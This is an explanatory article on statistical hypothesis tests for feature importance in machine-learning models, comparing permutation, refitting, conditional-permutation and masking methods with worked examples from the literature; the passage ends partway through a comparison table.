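# Hypothesis tests on machine-learning fits: the main frameworks and what their summaries hide

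## What does it mean to test a hypothesis on a machine-learning model?

A hypothesis test on a machine-learning model is a procedure for judging whether something a researcher notices in the model, usually that one input matters to its predictions, could be an accident of the particular data. The models are random forests (averages of many decision trees), boosted trees (trees added one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors) and neural networks. Researchers in medicine, ecology and the social sciences use these flexible models because they pick up curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance. The researchers would also like to report which variables matter, by about how much and with how much certainty, as scientists have long done with simpler equations.

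Any statistics package can run hypothesis tests on the simpler equations, using theory that is old. The theory for flexible models is recent, and several competing frameworks often test different hypotheses under the same name.

### What a regression table contains

James (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, works through data on the sales of one product in 200 markets, together with the amounts spent in each market on television, radio and newspaper advertising. In the language of machine learning, sales are the outcome and the three budgets are features. A straight line relating sales to television spending gives this row:

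| | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.0475 | 0.0027 | 17.67 | < 0.0001 |

The coefficient is the slope of the line. Budgets are in thousands of dollars and sales in thousands of units, so an extra $1,000 of television advertising is associated with about 47.5 more units sold. The standard error is roughly how far an estimated slope would typically be from the true one if someone collected data from 200 markets again. The slope plus or minus two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, here 0.042 to 0.053. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true slope.

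The other two columns concern a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, which here means that the true slope is zero. The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and the p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least that far from zero if the null were true. The p-value is not the probability that the null is true, and it does not measure how large or important an effect is. The American Statistical Association included both warnings in its six principles on p-values, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reproduces. With enough markets, a slope of half a unit per $1,000 would also have a p-value below 0.0001. Measuring how large an effect is requires a separate number, called an effect size, such as the slope.

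A test can wrongly reject a true null hypothesis or miss a real effect. The usual cutoff of p < 0.05 is supposed to hold the rate of the first error to 5%, and a test is valid if its real error rate is no higher than the stated one. James calculates that about five of 100 useless features will fall below 0.05 by luck. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. If a real effect would reach p < 0.05 in 80 out of 100 repeats of a study, the power is 80%. Judging a test requires both its error rate and its power, since a test that never rejects anything makes no false rejections but has zero power.

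### Why a forest or a network has no such row

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows an imaginary researcher who studies how language skills relate to mathematics grades in Portuguese schools. She first fits a straight line, which has a slope of 0.77 for the Portuguese grade, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available features, and the average squared error on new students drops from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra features and not from the network. The network has a great many weights, but no single weight gives the effect of the Portuguese grade on the prediction. A large weight can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

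One could still calculate a standard error for a single weight, but it would be of little use because "this weight is zero" isn't a hypothesis about students. Training the same network from another random start can produce quite different weights but nearly the same predictions. Similarly, a forest might use the Portuguese grade in hundreds of splits, at different thresholds, so no single split captures its effect.

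What every one of these models does have is a fitted function, the rule that turns feature values into a prediction. The researcher can feed it rows of data and score what comes out. Scoring requires a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions: with squared error, a forecast of 12 for a student who gets 15 costs 9. Average the loss over many students, remove the information in one feature, average again, and the increase is that feature's importance. Writing X_j for the feature in question and X_-j for all the others,

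importance of X_j = average loss using X_-j only − average loss using X_j and X_-j.

"The importance is zero" then takes the place of "the slope is zero" as the null hypothesis.

The estimand is the exact quantity that a test or interval is about. In the advertising example, it is the slope across all markets of that kind, and 0.0475 is an estimate of it. The formula for importance does not yet define an estimand, because it does not specify which fitted function supplies the predictions or how to remove a feature's information. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from these two choices.

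### One sentence, three claims

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package of the same name, separates three possible targets of inference: one fixed fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the population the data came from. For example, someone might claim that "age matters for predicting heart disease" using the data in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023), which trains a random forest on 60% of 918 patients.

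As a claim about the fixed model, the sentence means that this forest, grown from these 550 or so patients, predicts worse on new patients when it lacks the information in age. As a claim about the learning procedure, it means that forests grown with the same settings from other samples of that size would, on average, predict worse. As a claim about the population, it doesn't involve a forest and means that the best possible prediction from all the measurements is more accurate than the best possible prediction from all of them except age.

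A claim can be true of a fitted model but a poor guide to the procedure that produced it. In an earlier version of the same paper, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) point to a decision tree that happens never to split on some feature. That feature's importance in that tree is exactly zero, but a slightly different sample might have produced a tree that uses it. An interval for the procedure should also normally be wider than one for the fixed model, because it must cover random variation in the training sample as well as in the test cases.

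For squared error there is an exact formula for how far the fixed-model answer lies from the population answer. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, take two fitted functions, one with the feature and one without, and compare each with the ideal function for the same inputs. Call the average squared distance between a fitted function and its ideal the gap. Then

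fixed-model importance = population importance + gap without X_j − gap with X_j.

Suppose the population importance is 1.0, the full function has a gap of 0.6, and the reduced function has a gap of 0.2. The fixed-model importance is then 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, which understates the population importance. If the full function's gap were 1.5, the fixed-model importance would be −0.3, even though the population importance can never be negative.

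Zhao and Williamson prove that the discrepancy becomes negligible relative to ordinary sampling error if both fitted functions approach their ideals fast enough. Apart from some technical conditions, the typical distance must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. At exactly that rate, sixteen times the data halves the distance. This is a mild requirement by the standards of regression, where four times the data is enough to halve the error. But nobody can check it on real data, because the ideal functions are unknown. The theorem also excludes features whose importance is exactly zero, which is the null hypothesis. When a feature adds nothing, the two ideal functions are identical, so the loss difference is zero for every case and there is no variation from which to estimate the usual standard error. One remedy is to estimate the two average losses on separate halves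 of the data.

### Alone, or given the others

A feature can be informative on its own but add nothing useful once other features are included. In James's data, when newspaper advertising is the only feature, an extra $1,000 spent on it is associated with about 55 more units sold, with a p-value of about 0.001. When television and radio are added to the equation, the newspaper coefficient falls to −0.001, with a p-value of 0.86. Both results are valid, and they differ because newspaper and radio budgets have a correlation of 0.35. Markets with heavy newspaper spending tend to have heavy radio spending, so the newspaper-only coefficient reflects radio's association with sales.

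A feature's marginal association with the outcome is the association it has when we ignore all other features. Its conditional association is what remains once the other features are known, and if none remains, the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome. We can't tell from real data which features have one kind of association but not the other, so Burk and colleagues simulate a case. Features x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, x3 and x4 are each independent of all other features, and the outcome is 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. Here x2 has a strong marginal association with the outcome because it helps predict x1, but it adds no information about the outcome once x1 is known.

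A feature can also have a conditional association with the outcome but no marginal one. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The two coins together predict the outcome perfectly, but neither helps predict it alone.

The kind of association a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor needs marginal associations to learn which markers go along with a disease, and conditional associations to decide whether another blood test is worth ordering once the other results are in. No single importance score can measure both. Neither kind of association shows that changing a feature would change the outcome, since that causal claim requires an experiment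 or further assumptions.

### Why the fitting data cannot also do the testing

A flexible model can find patterns in pure noise. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees to predict a random outcome from 20 random features. The trees relied on several of the features, according to a measure of how much each feature changes the predictions, but none of the features improved the predictions on new data.

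If the researchers had measured importance on the training data, some of those features would probably have looked valuable. Training keeps a split because it lowers the loss on those data, so the lower loss is not evidence that the feature is useful. Ordinary regression can use the same data for fitting and testing because, when the equation is chosen in advance, the theory corrects for how much fitting two or three coefficients improves the apparent fit. There is no general correction of this kind for forests.

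Splitting the sample solves this problem. The researcher trains on one part and sets the rest aside as test data until the fitting is over. Suppose there are 400 test cases. For each, the researcher computes the loss without the feature minus the loss with it. If these differences average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the average is 5/√400 = 0.25, the t-statistic is 2, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.046. This is the textbook test for an average, and it works here because the fitted functions are fixed before the test data are used, so the 400 differences are independent draws from one distribution.

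Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training and testing, which lowers power, and the result depends somewhat on which cases land in which part. Many researchers therefore repeat the split and average the results, which also shifts the target of inference from the fixed model towards the learning procedure. But the repeated training sets share most of their cases, so the resulting models are more alike than independent ones would be, and a formula that assumes independence gives intervals that are much too narrow. Burk and colleagues include a correction for this and describe its coverage as improved but still imperfect.

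Splitting the data only fixes the problem of using it twice. It does not turn a claim about a fixed model into one about the population, as the simulation with x1 to x4 shows. Burk and colleagues trained one forest with x4 and one without, then compared their losses on held-back data. The p-value for x4, which has no connection with the outcome, was about 2 × 10⁻³³, although its importance was only 0.004, against 0.75 for x1. A likely cause is the forest software's default setting, under which each split chooses among a random subset of features whose size is the square root of the total, rounded down. That gives two candidates per split with four features but only one with three, so dropping any feature makes the forest slightly worse. The two forests probably do differ, but it would be false to conclude that x4 is related to the outcome.

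### The families of method

The existing methods differ mainly in how they take a feature's information away, or in what they put in place of importance.

- Shuffling. Permutation importance scrambles the feature's column in the test data and leaves the model as it is. It is cheap, and in its basic form concerns one fixed model.
- Refitting or masking. Refit importance, also known as leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, trains a second model without the feature. Masking keeps the first model and blanks the feature out, for instance by setting it to its average everywhere.
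- Conditional-independence tests. These start from the population null that X_j adds nothing once X_-j is known, and use machine learning as a tool for testing it.
- Coefficient-like summaries, which define one slope-like number for the population and let flexible models handle the other features, so that the researcher gets back something close to the row for television.
- Tests of size and direction. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, describes a framework by Messner that grades an effect from trivial to large and then tests whether it runs consistently upwards or downwards.
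- Intervals on curves. Here the researcher plots the average prediction, or its accumulated changes, against the feature's values and puts a band of uncertainty around the line.

Okoli argues that Messner's framework is prone to flattening, where a single verdict per feature hides curved, local or interacting relationships that a plot of the fitted function would show.

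## Does shuffling a feature give a valid p-value?

Shuffling a feature's column gives a valid p-value for one null hypothesis, that the feature is unrelated to both the outcome and every other feature. Few researchers want to test this, because they usually want to know whether the feature helps predict the outcome. When features are correlated, as they nearly always are in medicine or ecology, the p-value can be tiny for a feature that doesn't help.

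Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the rise in a model's average test loss when the cases trade values of one feature at random. For n test cases,

permutation importance of X_j = (1/n) × Σ [ L(y_i, f(x′_ij, x_i,-j)) − L(y_i, f(x_ij, x_i,-j)) ],

where f is the fitted function, L the loss, y_i the outcome of case i, and x′_ij the value that case i receives in the shuffle. For a linear model with squared error, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that the expected score is twice the squared slope times the feature's variance. A slope of 1 on a feature that varies evenly between 0 and 1 gives about 0.167.

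Training nearly always gives a useless feature a little weight, so its score on a finite test set is near zero and often positive. A positive score alone is therefore not a test, because it doesn't show how far above zero a useless feature could score by chance.

### Turning shuffles into a p-value

A permutation test supplies the missing yardstick by repeating the calculation on data for which the null hypothesis is true by construction. Suppose a forest that predicts blood pressure has an average squared error of 90 on test data. The researcher shuffles the blood pressures among the patients, retrains the forest, computes the error again, and does this 99 times. Two of the 99 runs have an error of 90 or lower. If blood pressure had no connection with the features, the real ordering would be just one more random ordering, equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. Its chance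 of being among the best three is 3/100, so

p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles) = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03.

Leaving out the "+1" gives 2/99, or 0.020, which is too low. The error is worst when no shuffled run does as well as the real one, because the p-value is then zero. With 99 shuffles, that would happen in one of every 100 studies of pure noise. With the "+1", the smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. A researcher who tests 100 features and divides the 0.05 cutoff by 100, to allow for false positives, needs at least 1,999 shuffles before any feature can pass.

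### What to shuffle

In the blood-pressure example, the researcher shuffles the outcome and tests the whole model, as Ojala and Garriga proposed for classifiers in 2010. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of all the features together. A rejection means the learning procedure found some real signal, but does not show which features carry it. The p-value is valid only if the researcher repeats every step on the shuffled data, including any tuning or feature selection that used the outcome.

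Altmann and colleagues (2010) also shuffle the outcome and refit, but they record each feature's importance on every run, which gives each feature its own null distribution. Forests are known to tend to give high importance to features with many categories. Those features also score highly on shuffled outcomes, so comparing each feature with its own null distribution corrects for this bias. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) describes a stricter variant that keeps only the largest importance from each run and uses those maxima to set one threshold for all features.

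The null hypothesis in Altmann's method is still that no feature predicts the outcome. Rejecting it for one feature means that the feature's importance is higher than it would be without any signal, but the feature may add nothing to the others. If a forest sometimes splits on a useless feature because it is closely correlated with a useful one, the useless feature can easily get a small p-value.

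A researcher can also keep the fitted model fixed and compare its test loss on the real data with its losses after many shuffles of one feature's column. This comparison is exact only if the feature is independent of the outcome and the other features jointly, so that a case with a shuffled value is as plausible as a real one. A rejection may therefore mean that the feature carries information about the outcome, or only that it is correlated with other features and the model gives it some weight.

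Many researchers skip the repeated shuffles and run a t-test on the increases in loss for individual cases. The null hypothesis is then that this particular model predicts no worse on shuffled data, so rejecting it supports a conclusion only about that model.

### Querying a model where it has no data

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, work out how correlation alone produces false positives in a linear model. Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the outcome equal the first feature plus noise, so that the second feature is useless. With limited training data, the fitted slopes might be 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The resulting error, apart from noise, is 0.1 times the difference between the features. That difference is usually small because the features move together,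 so it adds only 0.004 to the average squared error. Shuffling the second feature breaks the link between them and raises the added error to 0.020, which gives the useless feature an importance of 0.016.

More test data makes this worse. If the noise also has variance 1, the t-statistic for that 0.016 is about 1.1 with 400 test cases and above 5 with 10,000. The false importance depends on the fitted slopes, and adding test cases shrinks the standard error without changing those slopes.

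Flexible models have a larger problem, because their predictions away from the training data can be almost arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with both sex and pregnancy as features. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates rows for pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on the model's predictions for those rows.

Hooker and Mentch measured how much correlation distorts importance ranks by simulating 2,000 cases with ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, whose correlation they set to either 0 or 0.9. They fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and averaged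 the importance ranks over 50 simulations.

With no correlation, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked the first two features above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear model kept the correct order. This doesn't contradict the result of Chamma and colleagues, because a false importance of 0.016 barely changes a ranking but can be many standard errors from zero.

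A smaller simulation shows how a forest can make an irrelevant feature look important. Only the first of two correlated features affects the outcome, and the training cases lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling spreads the test cases across the square, including the corner where the first feature is high and the second is low. No training cases are near that corner, so each tree makes its predictions there by extending a region from one of the two populated ends of the diagonal. Trees that extend a region from the low end predict a low outcome, even though the first feature is high. Lowering the second feature therefore changes the forest's prediction, which gives that feature its apparent importance. Neural networks fail less systematically. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data disagreed much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal.

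Hooker and Mentch later expanded the paper with Zhou as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021). They concluded that a trustworthy score requires at least one more model or, in the words of the new subtitle, that "there is no free variable importance".

Shuffling a feature can give absurd results on real data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to 506 records of Boston house values. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the average squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so predicting the average for every house would have been far more accurate than using the model on the shuffled data. Restricting the shuffling to plausible combinations of feature values reduced the increase in error to about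 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected by shuffling, probably because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes.

### Is the target wrong, or only the estimate?

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) dispute the usual view, held by Ewald and colleagues, that ordinary shuffling can detect only marginal associations. They consider what shuffling would do to the ideal prediction function. If a feature adds nothing once the others are known, the ideal function does not use it, so shuffling it changes no predictions, however strongly it correlates with the outcome. In the earlier example of two coins, neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, yet shuffling either one ruins the ideal predictions. In both cases the score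 matches the conditional association.

The argument seems right for the ideal function, assuming the features affect the outcome's average and not just its spread, but it is less helpful for a fitted function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that a useless feature's estimated importance goes to zero if the model's reliance on it fades as the training data grow, but this does not establish an error rate for any actual sample. They write that for ordinary permutation importance "there is no fully valid available test." The t-test has problems even in large samples because a useless feature's loss differences all shrink towards zero. Zhao and Williamson's theorem avoids this problem by excluding such features.

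### Shuffling among similar cases

An obvious repair is to shuffle a feature only among cases that resemble each other on the other features. Strobl and colleagues proposed this for random forests in 2008. Their method divides the cases into cells at the cutpoints where the trees split the other features, then shuffles within each cell. A tall adult might then swap weights with another tall adult, but not with a toddler.

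Chamma and colleagues extend conditional permutation to any model. They train a second model, usually a random forest, to predict X_j from the other features. They shuffle only the residuals, the parts of X_j that the second model cannot predict, and add them back to its predictions. The rebuilt feature keeps its relationship with the other features but has no connection with the outcome beyond that relationship. Dividing the average increase in loss by its standard error gives a z-statistic, which is converted to a p-value. In the example with slopes of 0.9 and 0.1, the added error would be 0.004 both before and after the shuffle, so the false importance would disappear.

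They tested the method on 300 simulated cases with 100 features in ten correlated blocks, five of which contained a feature that mattered. With a neural network, the false-positive rate of ordinary shuffling rose above the intended 5% as the correlation within blocks increased to 0.8, while that of conditional shuffling stayed at 5%. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking useful features above useless ones.

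A broader comparison used 1,000 cases, 50 features and five kinds of relationship with the outcome. Conditional shuffling with a neural network reliably controlled the error rate and had high power. With a random forest, it still controlled the error rate but had poor power. Strobl's method had high power but did not reliably control the error rate. The developers of conditional shuffling ran these simulations with features drawn from bell curves, the setting where shuffling residuals works best. On data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, ordinary shuffling marked 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age. Conditional shuffling dropped 16 of them, but nobody knows which of the 16 were false positives.

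Shuffling residuals assumes that X_j scatters around its prediction in the same way everywhere. When it doesn't, some rebuilt cases are still impossible. Borgonovo and colleagues reduce the problem by converting each feature to a bell-curve scale before the shuffle and back afterward. They reran Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature design, for which they could calculate the true conditional importance of the first feature. That importance is 0.167 when the first two features are uncorrelated and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, because the second feature then supplies most of the same information. Their restricted shuffling gave estimates close to 0.033 with a linear model and a neural network, but more erratic estimates with a forest.

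The importance from ordinary shuffling stayed near 0.167 for the linear model and the network. The linear formula gives this value for a slope of 1, and even the true function would produce it, so Borgonovo and colleagues seem too harsh in treating the excess as inflation from extrapolation. Only the forest, whose importance was higher still, was clearly extrapolating badly. Ordinary and conditional shuffling measure different quantities, and two nearly identical features will both have a conditional importance close to zero even if one of them is essential.

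Conditional shuffling is also more likely to allow an exact test. If the replacement values follow the true distribution of X_j given the other features, then under the null hypothesis the real and rebuilt versions of a case are interchangeable. The loss should rise in about half the cases and fall in the other half, and a sign test can check this. Reyero Lobo and colleagues list this approach among the options that control false positives in finite samples. However, researchers rarely know that distribution and have to estimate it.

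### Faster tests for forests

Another way to avoid impossible cases is to shuffle the feature before training. The researcher grows one forest on the real data and another on data with that feature shuffled, then compares their errors on untouched test cases. *Statistical Inference on Tree Swallow Migrations with Random Forests* (2017) points out that a full permutation test would need two new forests for every shuffle. With 999 shuffles and 500 trees per forest, that is about a million trees.

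Coleman, Peng and Mentch (2019), in *Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests*, grow the two forests only once. They pool the trees, randomly split them into two new forests of equal size, and recompute the difference in error. They repeat the split many times and calculate the p-value with the "+1" correction. If the feature is useless, trees from the two forests should be interchangeable, so the original difference should look like the recomputed ones. The null hypothesis is about the learning procedure, and states that the two forests have the same expected error on the chosen test cases. They note that conditional independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for this hypothesis to hold.

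The proof treats the trees as nearly independent. To justify this, it requires that each tree's subsample grow more slowly than the square root of the number of cases, and that the number of trees not grow too fast. The paper's simulations used subsamples of about 95 cases out of 2,000, which is more than the square root of 2,000 (about 45), but the test still held its 5% error rate in all four simulated settings. Its power was high when the signal was about as strong as the noise, except for a feature that mattered only through its interaction with another.

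On a dataset of 25,727 birdwatching reports, this test used about 3,800 test cases, while an older test could handle only 25. The p-value was below 0.0001, which is clear evidence that the features help to predict sightings of tree swallows. On data about forest fires in Portugal, the overall p-value was 0.004, but wind speed was the only feature with an individual p-value below 0.05. That is weak evidence for wind in particular, because if none of a dozen features mattered, independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 nearly half the time.

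Hapfelmeier, Hornung and Haller (2022), in *Sequential Permutation Testing of Random Forest Variable Importance Measures*, save time by stopping the shuffling early. Suppose a researcher plans 999 shuffles and a cutoff of 0.05. Once 50 shuffles have matched the real importance, the p-value can no longer fall below the cutoff. For a useless feature, this typically takes only about 100 shuffles. The sequential rules in their software can also stop sooner, as soon as there is enough evidence in either direction.

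Another method needs even less computation because it builds its null distribution without repeated shuffling. R-universe's *Variable Importance Testing Approaches*, the manual for a software package, describes taking all the importance scores that are zero or negative and mirroring them around zero to approximate the null distribution. This can work for genetic data with thousands of useless features, but with 20 features there may be only a few scores to mirror.

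## What is tested when a feature is removed or masked?

Training a second model without a feature tests whether the remaining features can make up for its loss. Overwriting the feature with a fixed value in an existing model tests whether that model relies on it. The two tests can give opposite results when a feature has a near-duplicate. Some of these tests also measure only the effect on the typical case, so they can miss a feature that matters a great deal in one case in ten.

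### Training again without the feature

Lei and colleagues introduced refit importance, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The researcher splits the data in half, trains one model on the first half with all the features and another on the same half without X_j, and compares their errors on each case in the second half:

Δ_j = |y − prediction without X_j| − |y − prediction with X_j|.

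A positive Δ_j means the model without the feature made the larger error on that case. One way to test the feature is a t-test on the average of these differences. This test requires the prediction errors to have a finite variance, which they may not have when outcomes are extreme.

The other way is to test the median. A sign test counts the cases in which the error rose and compares that count with the number of heads expected from a fair coin. If the error rose in 60 of 100 cases, the one-sided p-value is 0.028. The sign test assumes almost nothing except that there are no ties. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, by ranking them and comparing the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. It often has more power, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their median, and differences in loss are often skewed.

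Lei and colleagues tried the median version on 200 simulated cases with 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. They trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets most slopes to zero, on half of the cases. It kept 17 features, including all five real ones. They refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn and calculated Wilcoxon intervals from the other half, widening them to allow for 17 comparisons. The intervals for the five real features were well above zero, and the other 12 were around zero. This was a fairly easy problem, because the features were independent and the relationship was linear.

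The hypothesis is about these two fitted models, not the population, which is why the useless feature x4 got a tiny p-value in the simulation by Burk and colleagues.

### The best achievable prediction

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, show how to estimate population importance, which does not depend on any particular fitted model. They start from a measure of how well a function predicts, such as the share of the outcome's variance that it explains (R²) or the share of cases that it classifies correctly. Then

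importance of X_j = predictiveness of the best function of all features − predictiveness of the best function of X_-j.

If the best possible predictions explain 60% of the variance with a blood test and 55% without it, the importance of the blood test is 0.05. The importance can't be negative, because the functions of all the features include those that don't use X_j.

To estimate it, the researcher trains two flexible models, one with the feature and one without, and subtracts their scores. This estimate needs no bias correction, although plugging machine-learning fits into a formula like this usually does require one. The ideal function maximizes predictiveness, so small departures from it barely lower the score. With R², the loss is exactly the average squared distance from the ideal function, divided by the outcome's variance, so a typical error of 0.1 standard deviations lowers R² by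 only 0.01. This is why the n^(−1/4) condition in Zhao and Williamson's theorem is so mild. Williamson and colleagues prove that, under the same condition and some others, the simple estimator is efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

They recommend cross-fitting, which divides the data into several parts, say five. The researcher trains on four parts, scores the fifth, repeats this until every part has been scored, and averages the scores. Every case then contributes to the score, but no model scores a case it trained on. Without cross-fitting, the proof holds only for models of limited complexity, and forests and neural networks can easily exceed the limit. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, provided the true importance isn't zero.

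### When the true importance is zero

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, explain the problem at zero with a simpler task, estimating the square of an average. If the true average is 3, the square of the sample average has a roughly bell-shaped error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the true average is 0, the square of the sample average cannot fall below the true value, and its error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. Importance measured with squared error behaves the same way, because it is the average squared distance between two ideal functions. When importance is close to zero, the error follows a pattern between these two, and the usual interval does not fit the error there or at zero.

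A test that compares the two models on the same cases then divides the mean difference in loss by its standard error, when both are approaching zero. Suppose a feature is useless, but by chance the model trained without it has an average loss that is 0.002 higher. If the case-by-case differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, then 2,500 test cases give a t-statistic of 0.002/(0.04/√2,500) = 2.5. More training data might improve both models and halve both the mean difference and the standard deviation. With 10,000 test cases, the false evidence for the feature would then be stronger, with a t-statistic of 0.001/(0.02/√10,000) = 5. Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, report this pattern in simulations with neural networks, where the false-positive rate of the uncorrected test rose as the datasets grew.

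Williamson and colleagues restore a valid test by estimating the two scores on separate halves of the data, with cross-fitting inside each half. Each score has its own sampling error, which doesn't vanish when the feature is useless. Because the halves are independent, the variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of their variances.

Evaluating the two sets of predictions on separate halves of the data reduces the test's power. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and the outcome contains normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Even perfect predictions have squared errors with a variance of 2, so the standard error of the difference is √(2/5,000 + 2/5,000), or about 0.028. An estimate must exceed about 0.047 to reach p < 0.05 in a one-sided test. If the true importance were 0.047, about half of studies would miss it. Comparing the same ideal predictions case by case on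 all 10,000 cases would give a t-statistic above 10.

The same calculation can test whether importance exceeds a positive threshold instead of zero. A researcher might decide in advance that a gain in R² of less than 0.01 is scientifically unimportant, and subtract 0.01 from the estimate before dividing by the standard error. Testing against a threshold is usually more sensible in very large samples, because the estimated importance of almost any slightly informative feature will be significantly different from zero.

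### Tests for networks and images

Dai and colleagues test the same kind of population hypothesis, but they mask the features under test before training, setting them to a constant, such as zero, in every case. They then train a second network on the masked data. A constant carries no information, so this amounts to refitting without those features. Masking is practical because the input keeps its shape, and a researcher can blank out a whole region of an image even if no single pixel matters.

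In one version of the test by Dai and colleagues, the two networks score separate halves of the test data, much as in the method of Williamson and colleagues. In another, both networks score the same cases, and the researcher adds a small random number to each loss difference so that the standard deviation cannot shrink to zero. Adding noise gives more power than splitting, but it makes the p-value depend partly on the random numbers. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the procedure over several random splits and combining the p-values.

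The test set must also be small compared with the training set, so that the error left over from training is small relative to sampling error. Their more cautious rule assigns 98,336 of 100,000 cases to training and the other 1,664 to testing. In their simulations, the false-positive rates stayed close to 5%.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose widening the standard error by an amount proportional to 1/√n. They point out that splitting the data and adding noise have essentially the same effect. All three methods give valid intervals that are wider than necessary when the importance is near zero. They knew of no interval that is valid everywhere and also narrows at the faster rate when the importance is zero.

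The choice of loss changes the hypothesis too. Suppose a symptom raises the probability of a disease from 60% to 90%. The best yes-or-no guess is "yes" with or without the symptom, so the symptom has zero importance for classification accuracy. But it has positive importance under cross-entropy, which scores the predicted probabilities. Dai and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy, zero importance is equivalent to conditional independence. With squared error, zero importance means only that the feature does not help predict the outcome's average.

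They also compared methods on one simulated dataset of 1,000 cases, in which three of five features had weak effects. Their tests of the three features together gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.018. Refit importance, applied to one feature at a time, gave 0.132, 0.791 and 0.180. A joint test can combine evidence across features and separate tests cannot, so this difference doesn't show that refitting is weaker. Dai and colleagues write that it is unclear how to use LOCO for a group of features, but Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell had already noted in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) that a researcher can leave out several features at once.

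### Masking without retraining

Refitting a large network once per feature is expensive. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, keep the trained model and overwrite the feature in the test data with a reference value v_j. For each test case they calculate

Δ_j = L(y, f(v_j, x_-j)) − L(y, f(x_j, x_-j)),

where f is again the fitted function and L the loss. For a continuous feature, v_j is normally its average in the training data. For a category, it is the most common value other than the case's own, so that "yes" becomes "no".

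They then apply a sign test to the median of these changes. With 7,500 test cases, a feature is significant at the 1% level if masking raises the loss in about 3,850 of them, or 51.3%. The error rate is exact for any sample size and any model, because when the true median is zero, the count follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Counts are whole numbers, so no cutoff gives an error rate of exactly 1% or 5%, and the result is decided at random when the count lands on the boundary. Inverting the test gives a confidence interval for the median change.

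The test is exact for the narrow hypothesis that masking this feature with this reference value does not raise this model's loss in more than half of cases. If training has given a small weight to a feature that has no connection with the outcome, and that weight happens to help, rejecting the hypothesis is still correct.

Giesecke and colleagues compared AICO with refit importance and four other procedures on an outcome that depended on 12 of 19 features through straight lines, curves and interactions. The other seven features had no effect. They trained a neural network on a million cases, tested it on another 500,000, and repeated this ten times. Two of the other procedures, the conditional permutation and holdout randomization tests, generate replacement values for a feature from the other features. The remaining two, both knockoff methods, compare each feature with an artificial copy.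 They later repeated the comparison 1,000 times without the knockoff methods, using 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases. The totals below are for the 5% significance level.

| Method | Real features found, ten runs (of 120) | Useless features flagged, ten runs (of 70) | Useless features flagged, 1,000 smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICO | 120 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Conditional permutation test | 120 | 5 | 6.4% |
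| Holdout randomization test | 120 | 4 | 5.1% |
| Refit importance | 120 | 2 | 10.3% |
| Deep knockoffs | 115 | 8 | – |
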